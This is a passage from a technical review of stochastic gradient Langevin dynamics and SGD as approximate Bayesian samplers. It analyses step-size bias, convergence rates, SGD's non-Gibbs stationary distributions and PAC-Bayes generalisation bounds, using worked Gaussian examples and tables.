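### What finite steps and minibatches do to the distribution

A real run differs from the ideal in that it stops after a finite time, takes steps of finite size and uses noisy gradients. A target with one weight shows the effects of step size and gradient noise exactly. Let the target be a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the step size be h. The update is

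x_new = (1 − h)x + √(2h)·ξ − h·e

where e is the minibatch error in the gradient, with mean zero and variance s². If v is the variance of x at stationarity, it must be the same before and after a step:

v = (1 − h)²v + 2h + h²s²

Solving gives v = (2 + hs²)/(2 − h). With h = 0.1, the variance is 2/1.9 ≈ 1.053 for exact gradients and 2.4/1.9 ≈ 1.263 for gradient noise of variance 4. The correct variance is 1, so the algorithm samples from a distribution that is too wide, as if β were too small.

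Even a run that starts with exactly the target distribution moves away from it. With h = 0.1 and exact gradients, one step takes the variance from 1 to 0.81 + 0.20 = 1.01. F therefore rises on that step, which could not happen in continuous time. A weaker property still holds in discrete time. For any process with fixed transition rules, the divergence from its own stationary distribution never rises above its initial value. Harel and colleagues use this property to bound the generalisation gap before convergence.

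An error that is small for one weight can be serious when summed over a whole network. The table is for a hypothetical Gibbs posterior over 471,000 independent Gaussian weights, the number in Dziugaite and Roy's network, with Gaussian gradient noise of variance 4 in the units of the example. The linear bound rises by the total divergence from the Gibbs posterior, divided by β = 49,000 as before.

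| Step size h | Variance, exact gradients | Variance, noisy gradients | Divergence with noisy gradients (nats) | Rise in the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.053 | 1.263 | 6,957 | 0.142 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.025 | 73 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 1.0005 | 1.0025 | 0.7 | 0.00002 |

With exact gradients, a step size of 0.1 would give a divergence of only 315 nats and raise the bound by 0.006, so most of the divergence in the first row comes from minibatch noise. Smaller steps remove this effect but slow the process down. The influence of the starting point falls by a factor of e in about 10 steps at h = 0.1 and about 1,000 steps at h = 0.001.

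For a real network, h corresponds to the step size η multiplied by the curvature of U, so the same η can be accurate in flat directions and much too large in steep ones.

The relative size of the two noise sources also depends on β. In one update, minibatch noise contributes a variance of η² times the gradient variance, and the injected noise contributes 2η/β. Their ratio is

ηβ × (gradient variance)/2

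At a step size of η = 0.01 and an inverse temperature of β = 500, the ratio of minibatch-noise variance to injected-noise variance is 2.5 times the gradient variance per weight. At β = 64,000 the multiplier rises to 320, so the gradient variance per weight must be well below 0.003 for the injected noise to dominate. Low temperatures therefore require either large minibatches or very small steps.

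Welling and Teh dealt with this by letting the step size fall towards zero. Early in training, minibatch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like stochastic gradient descent. Later the injected noise dominates, because its variance is proportional to the step size, while the variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to the square of the step size. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the process can travel any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum. In a demonstration with two parameters and 100 data points, they accurately recovered a posterior with two peaks using one example per step, which took 10,000 passes through the data, or a million steps. They acknowledge that the process explores ever more slowly as the steps shrink.

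### How fast the bias falls with the step size

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) bounds the Wasserstein distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the target. The bound assumes a strongly convex target, whose negative log-density has curvature between two positive limits everywhere, and unbiased gradients whose errors vary smoothly with the weights. If the gradient error has a finite fourth moment, the distance is at most of order h, where h is the step size. If only the variance is finite, the bound is of order h^(1/2), so a step size 100 times smaller reduces it by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

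They show with an example that variance alone is not enough for the faster rate. The target is again a standard Gaussian, but the gradient error is zero except on rare occasions, when it is very large. If the errors become rarer and larger while their variance stays the same, the stationary distribution keeps its variance but changes shape. At h = 0.1 and noise variance 4, Gaussian gradient noise moves the stationary distribution a Wasserstein distance of 0.10 from the one exact gradients give. In the limit of ever rarer errors, the distance is 0.46. At h = 0.01, the two distances fall to 0.01 and 0.14. A few mislabelled examples that produce huge gradients could have a similar effect.

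Such bounds can be far from tight. In the Gaussian case with h = 0.1 and variance 4, the true distance from the target is 0.124, while Paulin and Whalley's bound is about 1.55. Their theorem covers logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, where the prior supplies the minimum curvature, but not neural networks, because their loss surfaces are not convex.

### How long the process takes when the loss is not convex

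Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, replace convexity with a log-Sobolev inequality. The Gibbs posterior satisfies one with constant α > 0 if, for every distribution ρ,

KL(ρ‖Gibbs) ≤ (1/(2α)) × average under ρ of ‖∇log(ρ/Gibbs)‖²

The average on the right also controls the speed of the diffusion, because KL(ρ‖Gibbs) falls at a rate of 1/β times that average. The inequality therefore rules out a distribution that is far from the target and yet hardly moving. Combining the two facts gives

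KL(ρ at time t‖Gibbs) ≤ exp(−2αt/β) × KL(ρ at time 0‖Gibbs)

If the curvature of U is at least λ > 0 everywhere, then α is at least βλ. The temperature cancels, so the divergence falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt).

Weight decay alone supplies very little curvature. In a direction where the training loss is flat, the Gibbs posterior is the same as the prior, and the only force is the pull of weight decay, with strength 1/(βσ²). With Maurer and colleagues' values of σ = 5, β = 64,000 and η = 0.01, an initial displacement in that direction takes 160 million steps to shrink by a factor of e. Initialising the weights with a draw from the prior avoids this delay, because they already have the right spread in the flat directions.

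With a Gaussian prior and a loss between 0 and 1, the Gibbs posterior always satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, because adding a bounded function to the negative log-density preserves the property. However, this argument guarantees only a constant of e^(−β)/σ², which gives no useful limit on the running time when β is in the thousands.

For the discrete algorithm with full gradients, Vempala and Wibisono prove a similar exponential decay plus a term for the step size. If the curvature of the training loss is at most R in absolute value and there are d weights, the extra term in the divergence is

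8ηd(βR + 1/σ²)²/(βα)

Maurer and colleagues calculated the step size this would require for their smallest network, which has 392,500 weights. Even if R and α were both 1, the step size would have to be around 10⁻⁷ for the theory to distinguish the Gibbs posterior at β from the one at 2β. They used steps of 0.005 to 0.01, which are tens of thousands of times larger.

Their samples may still have been good, because the bound can be much larger than the true divergence. For the standard Gaussian at h = 0.1, Vempala and Wibisono's bound allows a divergence of 0.8 nats per weight, but the true divergence is 0.0007. A network has no exact solution to compare with, so there is no proof that its samples are good.

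Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyse the complete algorithm, including minibatches. They assume a smooth loss whose gradient points away from the origin at large distances, so that descent leads back inwards. Weight decay ensures this if the gradient of the original loss is bounded. With minibatches of size b, the Wasserstein distance from the Gibbs distribution after k steps is at most

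(C₀·b^(−1/4) + C₁·η^(1/4))·kη + C₂·exp(−αkη/β)

where the constants depend on β, d and the loss. The terms correspond to minibatch noise, step size and finite time. The first two grow with the running time kη because the proof compares SGLD with the diffusion over the entire run and lets the errors accumulate. In the Gaussian case above, the actual bias levels off. To make the bound small, one first chooses a long enough running time and then a small enough step and a large enough minibatch.

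Because of the fourth roots, this takes a lot of computation. Raginsky and colleagues set the step size η to at most (ε/log(1/ε))⁴, where ε is an accuracy parameter, and suggest a minibatch size of at least 1/η. For ε = 0.1, the step size is at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the minibatch has at least 281,000 examples, more than MNIST contains.

The required running time depends on the spectral gap, which sets the rate at which the slowest-fading differences between the sampler's distribution and the Gibbs distribution disappear. For a function g of the weights, consider the ratio of the average of ‖∇g‖² to the variance of g, both under the Gibbs distribution. The spectral gap is the smallest value of this ratio over all non-constant g. Suppose the loss has two valleys with a barrier between them, and let g be 0 in one valley and 1 in the other, changing only on the barrier. The variance of g is substantial,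 but its gradient is non-zero only where the Gibbs distribution has almost no probability, so the ratio is tiny, and the spectral gap is at least as small.

Raginsky and colleagues' general estimate allows the inverse of the gap to be as large as the exponential of a multiple of β + d, up to logarithmic factors. They call this estimate very conservative. The dependence on d may disappear for problems with more structure, and it does for a smoothed version of the loss that they give. The exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several local minima, because the time to cross a barrier of height Δ in U is roughly proportional to exp(βΔ). For Δ = 0.01, exp(βΔ) is about 22,000 at β = 1,000 and about 10²¹³ at β = 49,000. With the general estimate, Raginsky and colleagues choose β proportional to log n, and log n is about 11 for 60,000 examples.

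Failing to cross barriers need not loosen the PAC-Bayes bound much, because the Gibbs posterior restricted to one region can come close to minimising the bound, as the previous section showed. At β = 49,000, restricting the posterior to a valley that holds e⁻⁴⁹⁰ of the total probability raises the linear bound by 0.01. However, the convergence theorems above do not show that a run reaches the right distribution within its valley, because they cover convergence to the full Gibbs posterior.

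### What an accept–reject step repairs

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm removes the step-size bias. It treats the noisy gradient step from θ to θ′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min{1, [Gibbs(θ′)·q(θ′→θ)]/[Gibbs(θ)·q(θ→θ′)]}

where q is the probability density of proposing one point from the other. After a rejection, the weights stay where they are for that step. Z cancels from the ratio, so one can compute it from the training loss and the prior. The rule makes the flow of probability from θ to θ′ equal to the flow back, and the Gibbs posterior is then exactly stationary for any step size. In the Gaussian example, the variance would be 1 instead of 1.053.

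The correction requires computing the training loss on the full dataset at every step. A minibatch estimate is too inaccurate because β multiplies its error. At β = 49,000, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two losses changes the logarithm of the ratio by 490. Welling and Teh left the correction out to save computation, arguing that the rejection rate tends to zero as the step size does.

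An accept–reject step also doesn't shorten the time it takes to move between valleys, because the proposals are still small local moves and the process must still climb the barrier. If the step size is too large for the curvature of the loss, the algorithm rejects most proposals, and the weights barely move.

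## Does ordinary SGD, with no added noise, do the same?

Practitioners usually train networks with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), such as Adam or SGD with momentum. Plain SGD is the SGLD update without the injected noise, so once the starting weights are set, all of its randomness comes from the choice of minibatches. SGD would sample approximately from a Gibbs distribution if this minibatch noise had the same strength in every direction and at every setting of the weights. In neural networks the noise varies with both, and the resulting mismatch with the Gibbs distribution can be large enough to make the bound useless.

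### Step size over batch size as a temperature

The case for SGD as a sampler starts near a minimum of the training loss. In a direction with curvature λ, the loss is roughly ½λx², so the gradient pulls x back towards the minimum with strength λx. Let c be the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction. A minibatch of b examples then has gradient noise of variance c/b, and for a small step size η the pull and the noise balance when x has variance

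ηc/(2bλ)

The Gibbs distribution with a flat prior has variance 1/(βλ), so the two agree if

β = 2b/(ηc)

The ratio of step size to batch size therefore acts like a temperature. With c = 1, η = 0.1 and b = 100, β would be 2,000, and doubling the batch size would double it. Weight decay with coefficient w corresponds to a Gaussian prior of variance 1/(βw), so changing the batch size also changes the implied prior. With w = 0.0005, the variance is 1 at β = 2,000 and falls to ½ if the batch size doubles.

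Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked this out for all directions together. They assume Gaussian minibatch noise with a constant covariance matrix C, a quadratic loss with curvature matrix A, and steps small enough to treat time as continuous. SGD then settles into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ solves

AΣ + ΣA = (η/b)C

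In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the spread of SGD's iterates closely matched this prediction. Momentum rescales Σ without changing its shape, so it changes only the temperature.

A single β fits every direction only if c is the same in all of them. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the same condition: SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if the gradient covariance were constant and proportional to the identity matrix. For other constant covariances, Mandt and colleagues show that multiplying each gradient by (2b/n)·C⁻¹ makes the stationary distribution equal to the Bayes posterior, which is the Gibbs posterior at β = n. This shortens the steps in noisy directions. Ordinary SGD does not multiply by this matrix, which would have about 222 billion entries for a network with 471,000 weights.

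### Similar functions do not imply similar weights

Another argument for SGD as a sampler is based on the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run at the first epoch without training errors, and recorded how the network labelled the same 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which approximates the Bayes posterior of a very wide network.

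Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias towards functions that generalise is already present in the untrained network, and that SGD adds "second order differences" that depend on its settings.

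Later work qualified this conclusion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how much of the weight space of binary networks gives each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based training generalised better than random sampling of weights that fit the data, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. The close agreement at 10,000 examples may therefore not extend to small datasets. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayes posterior, "likely false" for real networks. It defends the weaker claim that the optimiser selects among low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior.

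Even if the functions agreed perfectly, the PAC-Bayes question would remain open, because the bound's penalty compares distributions over weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves every prediction unchanged. Two distributions over weights can therefore produce identical labellings and still have an infinite divergence from each other.

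### Two curvatures, one temperature

Gradient noise in trained networks tends to be strongest in steep directions. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, model its variance as roughly proportional to curvature, which they describe as an empirical observation and not a general theorem. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other, the minibatch noise variance in each direction is 100 times the curvature, and the step size is 0.0002. Curvature scales both the noise variance and the pull back towards the minimum, so it cancels, and SGD spreads equally far in both directions.

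| | Shallow direction | Steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 100 |
| Minibatch noise variance | 100 | 10,000 |
| SGD's stationary variance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gibbs variance at β = 100, flat prior | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| β that would match SGD's variance | 100 | 1 |
| Divergence from Gibbs (nats) | 0 | 47.2 |

For two Gaussians with the same centre and variance ratio r, the divergence is ½(r − 1 − log r), which is 47.2 nats at r = 100. By the formula derived earlier, dividing this by β gives the amount by which SGD's distribution exceeds the minimum of the linear bound's objective, which is 0.47. This excess comes mainly from the training loss, to which the steep direction adds an average of 0.5 under SGD and 0.005 under the Gibbs distribution.

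A smaller step size helps, but it reduces the variance in both directions together. Mandt and colleagues' formula for the best single step size gives about 0.000004, a fiftieth of the previous value. Both variances then become about 0.0002, which is fifty times too small for the shallow direction and twice too large for the steep one. The remaining divergence is 1.6 nats, or 0.016 in the objective.

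This remainder adds up over many weights. Suppose half of 471,000 independent directions had one curvature and the other half had 100 times that curvature, again with noise proportional to curvature. Even at the best step size, SGD's distribution would be about 381,000 nats from the Gibbs distribution, which would raise the linear bound by 7.8 at β = 49,000. Real networks have many nearly flat directions where the prior matters more than the loss, so this figure only illustrates the scale of the problem.

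### SGD minimises a free energy, but not that of the loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, describe SGD's stationary distribution for noise of any shape. In continuous time, it minimises

(average of Φ under ρ) − (1/β)·(entropy of ρ)

Here β is proportional to b/η, and the potential Φ depends on the loss and the noise covariance. The entropy term corresponds to a uniform prior over a bounded region. Φ is proportional to the training loss only if the noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions) and does not vary with the weights. In the two-curvature example, Φ at β = 100 has curvature 1 in both directions, so SGD behaves as if the steep direction were as shallow as the other.

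The free-energy form is not very informative by itself, because any stationary distribution with a positive density minimises a free energy of this kind if one defines Φ as −(1/β) times the log of that density. Its relevance to the PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far Φ is from the training loss.

Chaudhari and Soatto computed the covariance of the gradients for small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its rank, counted with a numerical-precision threshold, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so most directions have almost no minibatch noise. If the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions, the stationary variance is zero in any direction without noise, and zero variance in even one direction makes the divergence from a Gaussian prior infinite. Mandt and colleagues assume noise in every direction, and note that adding a little isotropic Gaussian noise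 would guarantee it. This addition amounts to SGLD with very little injected noise.

Anisotropic noise can also keep the weights drifting around closed loops while their probability density stays constant. The Langevin diffusion, by contrast, has no net flow of probability anywhere at the Gibbs posterior. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and found slow periodic components in the weights, and correlations that lasted much longer than they would under Brownian motion. Their theory assumes that the circulating part of the motion neither gathers nor disperses probability. In their 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng likewise conclude that training need not have an equilibrium Gibbs description.

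Where the loss is flat but the noise varies with position, the stationary density is inversely proportional to the noise variance, because the weights leave noisy places faster than less noisy ones. If the noise variance on the left half of a flat stretch is twice that on the right, SGD spends two thirds of its time in the stretch on the right half. A Gibbs distribution with a flat prior would give the two halves equal probability.

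### Which valley SGD prefers in the long run

Raginsky and colleagues' convergence theorem for SGLD does not carry over to plain SGD. Matching SGD's noise requires β proportional to 1/η, and the diffusion's convergence time can grow exponentially with β, so the errors from finite steps accumulate faster than the process converges. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, avoid the diffusion and estimate the probability of the rare runs of gradient errors that carry the weights uphill. For small η, they find that the share of time SGD spends near a connected set i of critical points is roughly proportional to

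exp(−E_i/η)

The energy E_i is calculated from the most likely routes into that set from all the others, with each route scored by how unlikely the noise needed to follow it is. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere and in every direction, E_i is 2/σ² times the training loss, up to a constant. The result is a Gibbs distribution with β = 2/(ησ²), which agrees with the single-valley calculation. For other noise, the set with the lowest energy need not contain the global minimum of the loss.

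A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Valley A has a minimum training loss of 0.10, valley B has a minimum of 0.20, and the barrier between them is at 0.40. Let the gradient noise be Gaussian, with variance 4 on A's side of the barrier and 1 on B's side. The difficulty of escaping a valley is measured by twice the climb divided by the noise variance, which is 0.15 for A and 0.40 for B. SGD therefore favours B, the valley with the higher loss, by a factor of about exp(0.25/η), or roughly 150 at η = 0.05. If the variance were 1 on both sides, SGD would favour A by a factor of about 55 at the same η.

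The formula holds for a given network in the limit of small steps. It requires some noise in every direction at every point, which is hard to reconcile with the low-rank measurements. It also leaves out the widths of the valleys, which have a large effect in high dimensions. A valley that is 10% wider in each of 471,000 directions has e^44,900 times the volume. For the factor exp(0.25/η) to outweigh this, η would have to be below about 0.000006.

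### Noise that fades as the network learns

Under squared loss, a network that fits every training example exactly has zero gradient on each one, so minibatch noise vanishes and SGD stops. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analyse this effect in networks made only of matrix multiplications. Such a network learns to reproduce a target matrix one component at a time. With noise-free labels, the stationary distribution along each component is a point mass, as it is for gradient descent without noise. If the labels are noisy, the gradients on the training examples are never all zero at once, and the distribution is approximately Gibbs. The derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the target, but experiments without these assumptions agreed with it qualitatively.

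In nonlinear networks, SGD can settle into one valley well before training ends because its noise fades. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on MNIST and switched to full-batch gradient descent at various points. Without minibatch noise, each continuation descended into the valley SGD occupied at the switch. Later switches led to flatter valleys with lower test loss until a "freezing time", after which the continuations misclassified nearly the same test images. Across many combinations of step size η and batch size b, with 20 runs of each, a larger η/b delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions, although test accuracy changed little.

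They explain the preference with a model of two equally deep valleys in which the noise is proportional to curvature. If one valley has four times the curvature of the other, the noise has the same effect as doubling the barrier around the flat valley and halving the one around the sharp valley. A Gibbs distribution would also favour the flat valley, because it is wider, but SGD favours it more strongly. Which valley SGD ends in depends on when movement between valleys stops, so even an exact formula for the stationary distribution would not predict where a finite run ends.

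The most favourable recent evidence for a thermodynamic description comes from scale-invariant networks, whose outputs do not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Normalisation layers give many modern networks a similar property. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, studied SGD with weight decay on such networks. Noise lengthens the weight vector and weight decay shortens it, until the length settles at a fixed value. If the noise is isotropic, the direction of the vector then follows a Gibbs distribution with temperature

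1/β = √(ηwσ²/(2(d − 1)))

where w is the weight-decay coefficient, σ² the noise variance at unit length and d the number of weights. Quadrupling the weight decay doubles the temperature, whereas in SGLD weight decay sets the prior and leaves β alone.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues prove that this distribution minimises a thermodynamic potential, which is the training loss plus a weight-decay term, minus temperature times entropy. They also tested the theory on real networks, whose noise is not isotropic, and it accurately predicted how the entropy of the stationary distribution changes with step size and weight decay. These tests support the temperature analogy, but a distribution can have the predicted entropy without having the Gibbs shape. A PAC-Bayes bound would also need a prior over directions alone, because a distribution over weights confined to a sphere of fixed radius has an infinite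 divergence from a Gaussian prior over the whole space.

### Finite steps and flat directions

Even isotropic noise does not give an exact Gibbs distribution at a finite step size. For a quadratic loss, *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) reports that SGD's variance exceeds the Gibbs variance by the same amount as that of SGLD with exact gradients, and the excess is largest in steep directions.

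Ignashin and colleagues argue that the usual diffusion model can fail more seriously, because each minibatch has its own curvature as well as its own gradient. Suppose that the curvature varies between minibatches with mean λ and variance Γ, and that the gradient noise at the minimum has variance s². The stationary variances are

- actual SGD: ηs²/[λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ]
- diffusion model: ηs²/(2λ − ηΓ)

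The difference comes from a term of order η² that the diffusion model leaves out. For λ = 1, s² = 1, Γ = 1 and η = 0.5, the variance is 0.50 under SGD and 0.33 under the diffusion model. If Γ rises to 3.2, the diffusion model gives a variance of 1.25, but the variance of SGD grows without limit. At η = 0.01 and Γ = 1, the two formulas differ by half a per cent, so the criticism applies mainly to large steps.

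In nearly flat directions, the same analysis predicts that the variance of the weights keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, and experiments on vision and language models were consistent with this. By the end of the runs, the weights had not reached a stationary distribution in those directions. Weight decay would eventually stop the growth, but this takes a very long time if its coefficient is small.

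### What a PAC-Bayes bound can still say about SGD

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior, including the distribution of SGD's final weights over random starts and minibatches. Evaluating the bound requires that distribution's divergence from the prior, which nobody knows how to compute for a real network. With a continuous prior, the divergence is infinite if SGD always starts from the same weights. A finite dataset allows only finitely many sequences of minibatches, so a run of fixed length has finitely many possible endpoints, each with prior probability zero. Drawing the starting weights from a continuous distribution can make the divergence finite, but a posterior concentrated on the single weight vector that a practitioner keeps still has infinite divergence.

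When the divergence is finite, SGD's bound exceeds the minimum by KL(ρ‖Gibbs)/β, and nothing in the algorithm drives that term towards zero. This gap concerns only the guarantee, so SGD's weights may predict better or worse than a draw from the Gibbs posterior.

The usual remedy is to place a Gaussian around the weights that SGD found and evaluate the bound for that Gaussian, as Dziugaite and Roy did. The guarantee then covers the network with randomly perturbed weights, and its value depends on how far the weights can be perturbed before the training loss rises substantially. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives such a guarantee from the curvature of the loss at the end of training. With an isotropic prior chosen without the data, this guarantee is vacuous for real networks unless the curvature is nearly the same across all parameters.

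## Does the guarantee hold if training stops early?

The guarantee still holds for Langevin diffusion stopped early, provided the run starts from the prior and the temperature stays constant. Harel and colleagues proved in May 2025 that the divergence of the weights' distribution from the prior is then at most β times the average training loss at the start, however long the run lasts. Earlier guarantees required convergence or depended on the length of the run, the size of the gradients or constants exponential in β.

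### Adding the distance to the Gibbs posterior

Raginsky and colleagues split the generalisation gap of an SGLD run into two parts. The first is the gap of the Gibbs posterior, and the second is the difference between the run and that posterior in training loss and expected loss.

The Gibbs posterior's generalisation gap can be bounded through its stability, meaning how little it changes when one training example is replaced by another. A replacement changes the average loss by 1/n of the difference between the two examples' losses. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this multiplies the unnormalised density by a factor between exp(−β/n) and exp(β/n). At β = 6,000 and n = 60,000, the factor is between 0.90 and 1.11. Raginsky and colleagues allow unbounded losses and use a log-Sobolev inequality instead, which gives a bound of order (β + d)²/n divided by the spectral gap. This bound falls as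 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of the square-root bound.

The convergence theorem described earlier guarantees a small difference between the run and the Gibbs posterior only after very long training. The method therefore gives its weakest guarantees early in training, even though there is no generalisation gap before training begins, because the initial random weights do not depend on the data.

### Adding up information along the path

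Another approach starts from zero and limits how much each step can reveal about the sample. Injected noise helps by masking the exact gradient.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, gave two bounds of this kind. One compares runs on two samples that differ in a single example. Without noise, a run that passes close to a ridge between two valleys may end in a different valley when one example changes. With noise, the choice of valley is random for both samples, and the new example only shifts the probabilities. If the gradients of two examples never differ by more than K and the loss never exceeds C, the diffusion's expected gap at time T is at most

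KC√(βT)/(√2·n)

The limit is 0.02 for K = C = 1, β = 6,000, n = 60,000 and T = 500 (50,000 steps of size 0.01). It is proportional to K, which can be very large for a deep network. For SGLD with one example per step, the proof of this rate requires step sizes of at most log 2/(βK²), or about 0.0001 here.

Mou and colleagues regard the dependence on time as useful. Networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, so a bound that grows during training can distinguish the two cases.

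Their other bound follows the divergence from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ. If the run starts from this prior and the weight decay matches it, then

KL(ρ at time T‖π) ≤ (β/2) × integral from 0 to T of exp(−(T − t)/(2βσ²)) × (average of ‖∇L̂‖² at time t) dt

The exponential factor shrinks the contribution of early gradients, because noise and weight decay gradually erase their effect. This shrinking is very slow at realistic settings. With σ = 5, β = 6,000 and steps of 0.01, a gradient's contribution takes 30 million steps to fall by a factor of e.

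In continuous-time gradient descent without noise, the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇L̂‖², so the integral of the squared gradient equals the total fall in the loss. A fall of 0.693 at β = 6,000 contributes 2,079 nats. With noise, the weights keep moving uphill and the gradient keeps pulling them back, so the integral continues to grow after the loss has levelled off. Near a minimum, its contribution grows per unit of time by about half the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If that sum is 100, a run of 50,000 steps adds 25,000 nats. The number of weights therefore affects the bound through the gradients, although it does not appear in the formula.

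In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea and colleagues (2019) reduce each step's contribution to the bound by letting the prior see part of the sample and use it to predict the next update. The penalty depends on the prediction error, which they call gradient incoherence. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, when the prior has seen all but one example, this error is the difference between the missing example's gradient and the average gradient of the others. The difference matters only when the minibatch contains the missing example, which happens in one step out of 600 for minibatches of 100 from 60,000 examples.

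The same idea has uses beyond SGLD. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) combines this prior with a bound for ordinary SGD, using an auxiliary trajectory that resembles SGLD. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization* (Cherian, Taube and colleagues, 2020) tunes hyperparameters with a penalty on differences between training and validation gradients along the path.

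### Why path sums grow, and the cost of stopping them

*Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) traces the growth to a step in the proofs that bounds the information in the final weights by the information in the whole sequence of weights. The information in the whole sequence can only increase as the run continues, and using it is wasteful because the predictor uses only the final weights.

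Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, directly compare the final distributions of two runs whose samples differ in only one example. Most minibatches omit that example, and in those steps the two distributions move closer together. This offsets their separation in the remaining steps, so the bound levels off. For a loss with bounded gradients and weight decay, the bound contains a term proportional to √(ηd), where η is the step size. Keeping this term near 1/n requires a step size of order 1/(n²d), which is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 60,000 examples and 471,000 weights. The constants are also exponential in β, unless the weight-decay coefficient is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the loss.

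Futami and Fujisawa track the KL divergence between training runs on two independent samples. Differences between the samples' gradients increase it, and a log-Sobolev inequality limits its growth. The resulting bound falls as 1/√n at any point in training and for any sufficiently small fixed step size. However, according to Harel and colleagues' comparison, the bound contains a factor of exp(8βC) when the loss is at most C. For C = 1 and β = 10, this factor is about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

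### Divergence from the Gibbs posterior never increases

Harel and colleagues don't need a convergence rate. Let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t over many runs on the same sample. The process must be Markov and time-invariant, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one and the transition rules never change.

Imagine two copies of the process, one starting from p₀ and the other from the Gibbs posterior. For each copy, consider the joint distribution of its initial weights and its weights at time t. The transition probabilities are the same for both copies, so they cancel in the log-ratio, and the divergence between the joint distributions is KL(p₀‖Gibbs). Ignoring the initial weights cannot increase the divergence, since discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The second copy still has the Gibbs posterior as its distribution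 at time t, because that distribution is stationary. Therefore

KL(p_t‖Gibbs) ≤ KL(p₀‖Gibbs)

Harel and colleagues credit this argument to Thomas Cover, who described it as a form of the second law of thermodynamics. When the stationary distribution is uniform, the inequality means that entropy never decreases.

A PAC-Bayes bound needs the divergence from the prior instead. Rearranging the identity derived earlier for the Gibbs posterior gives, at any time,

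KL(p_t‖π) = KL(p_t‖Gibbs) − βL̂(p_t) − log Z

If the run starts from the prior, the left side is zero at t = 0, which gives

KL(p₀‖Gibbs) = βL̂(π) + log Z

By the second law, the right side is also an upper limit on KL(p_t‖Gibbs). Substituting it into the formula for KL(p_t‖π) adds one log Z and subtracts another, so the partition function cancels:

KL(p_t‖π) ≤ β[L̂(π) − L̂(p_t)] ≤ βL̂(π)

The last step requires only that the loss be non-negative. For the diffusion, the result also follows because F(ρ) = L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β starts at L̂(π) and, as noted earlier, never increases. The second-law argument also covers processes that move in discrete steps.

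Each nat of divergence from the prior requires the average training loss to fall by at least 1/β. If a run at β = 6,000 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.1, the divergence is at most 3,558 nats.

Harel and colleagues' bound on the gap between expected and training error, averaged over runs, is

gap ≤ √([βL̂(π) + log(1/δ)]/(2n))

The errors can be classification errors even if L̂(π) is a cross-entropy. A binary classifier that gives both classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.693, and standard initialisations give a value near this. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.186 at β = 6,000 and about 0.59 at β = n.

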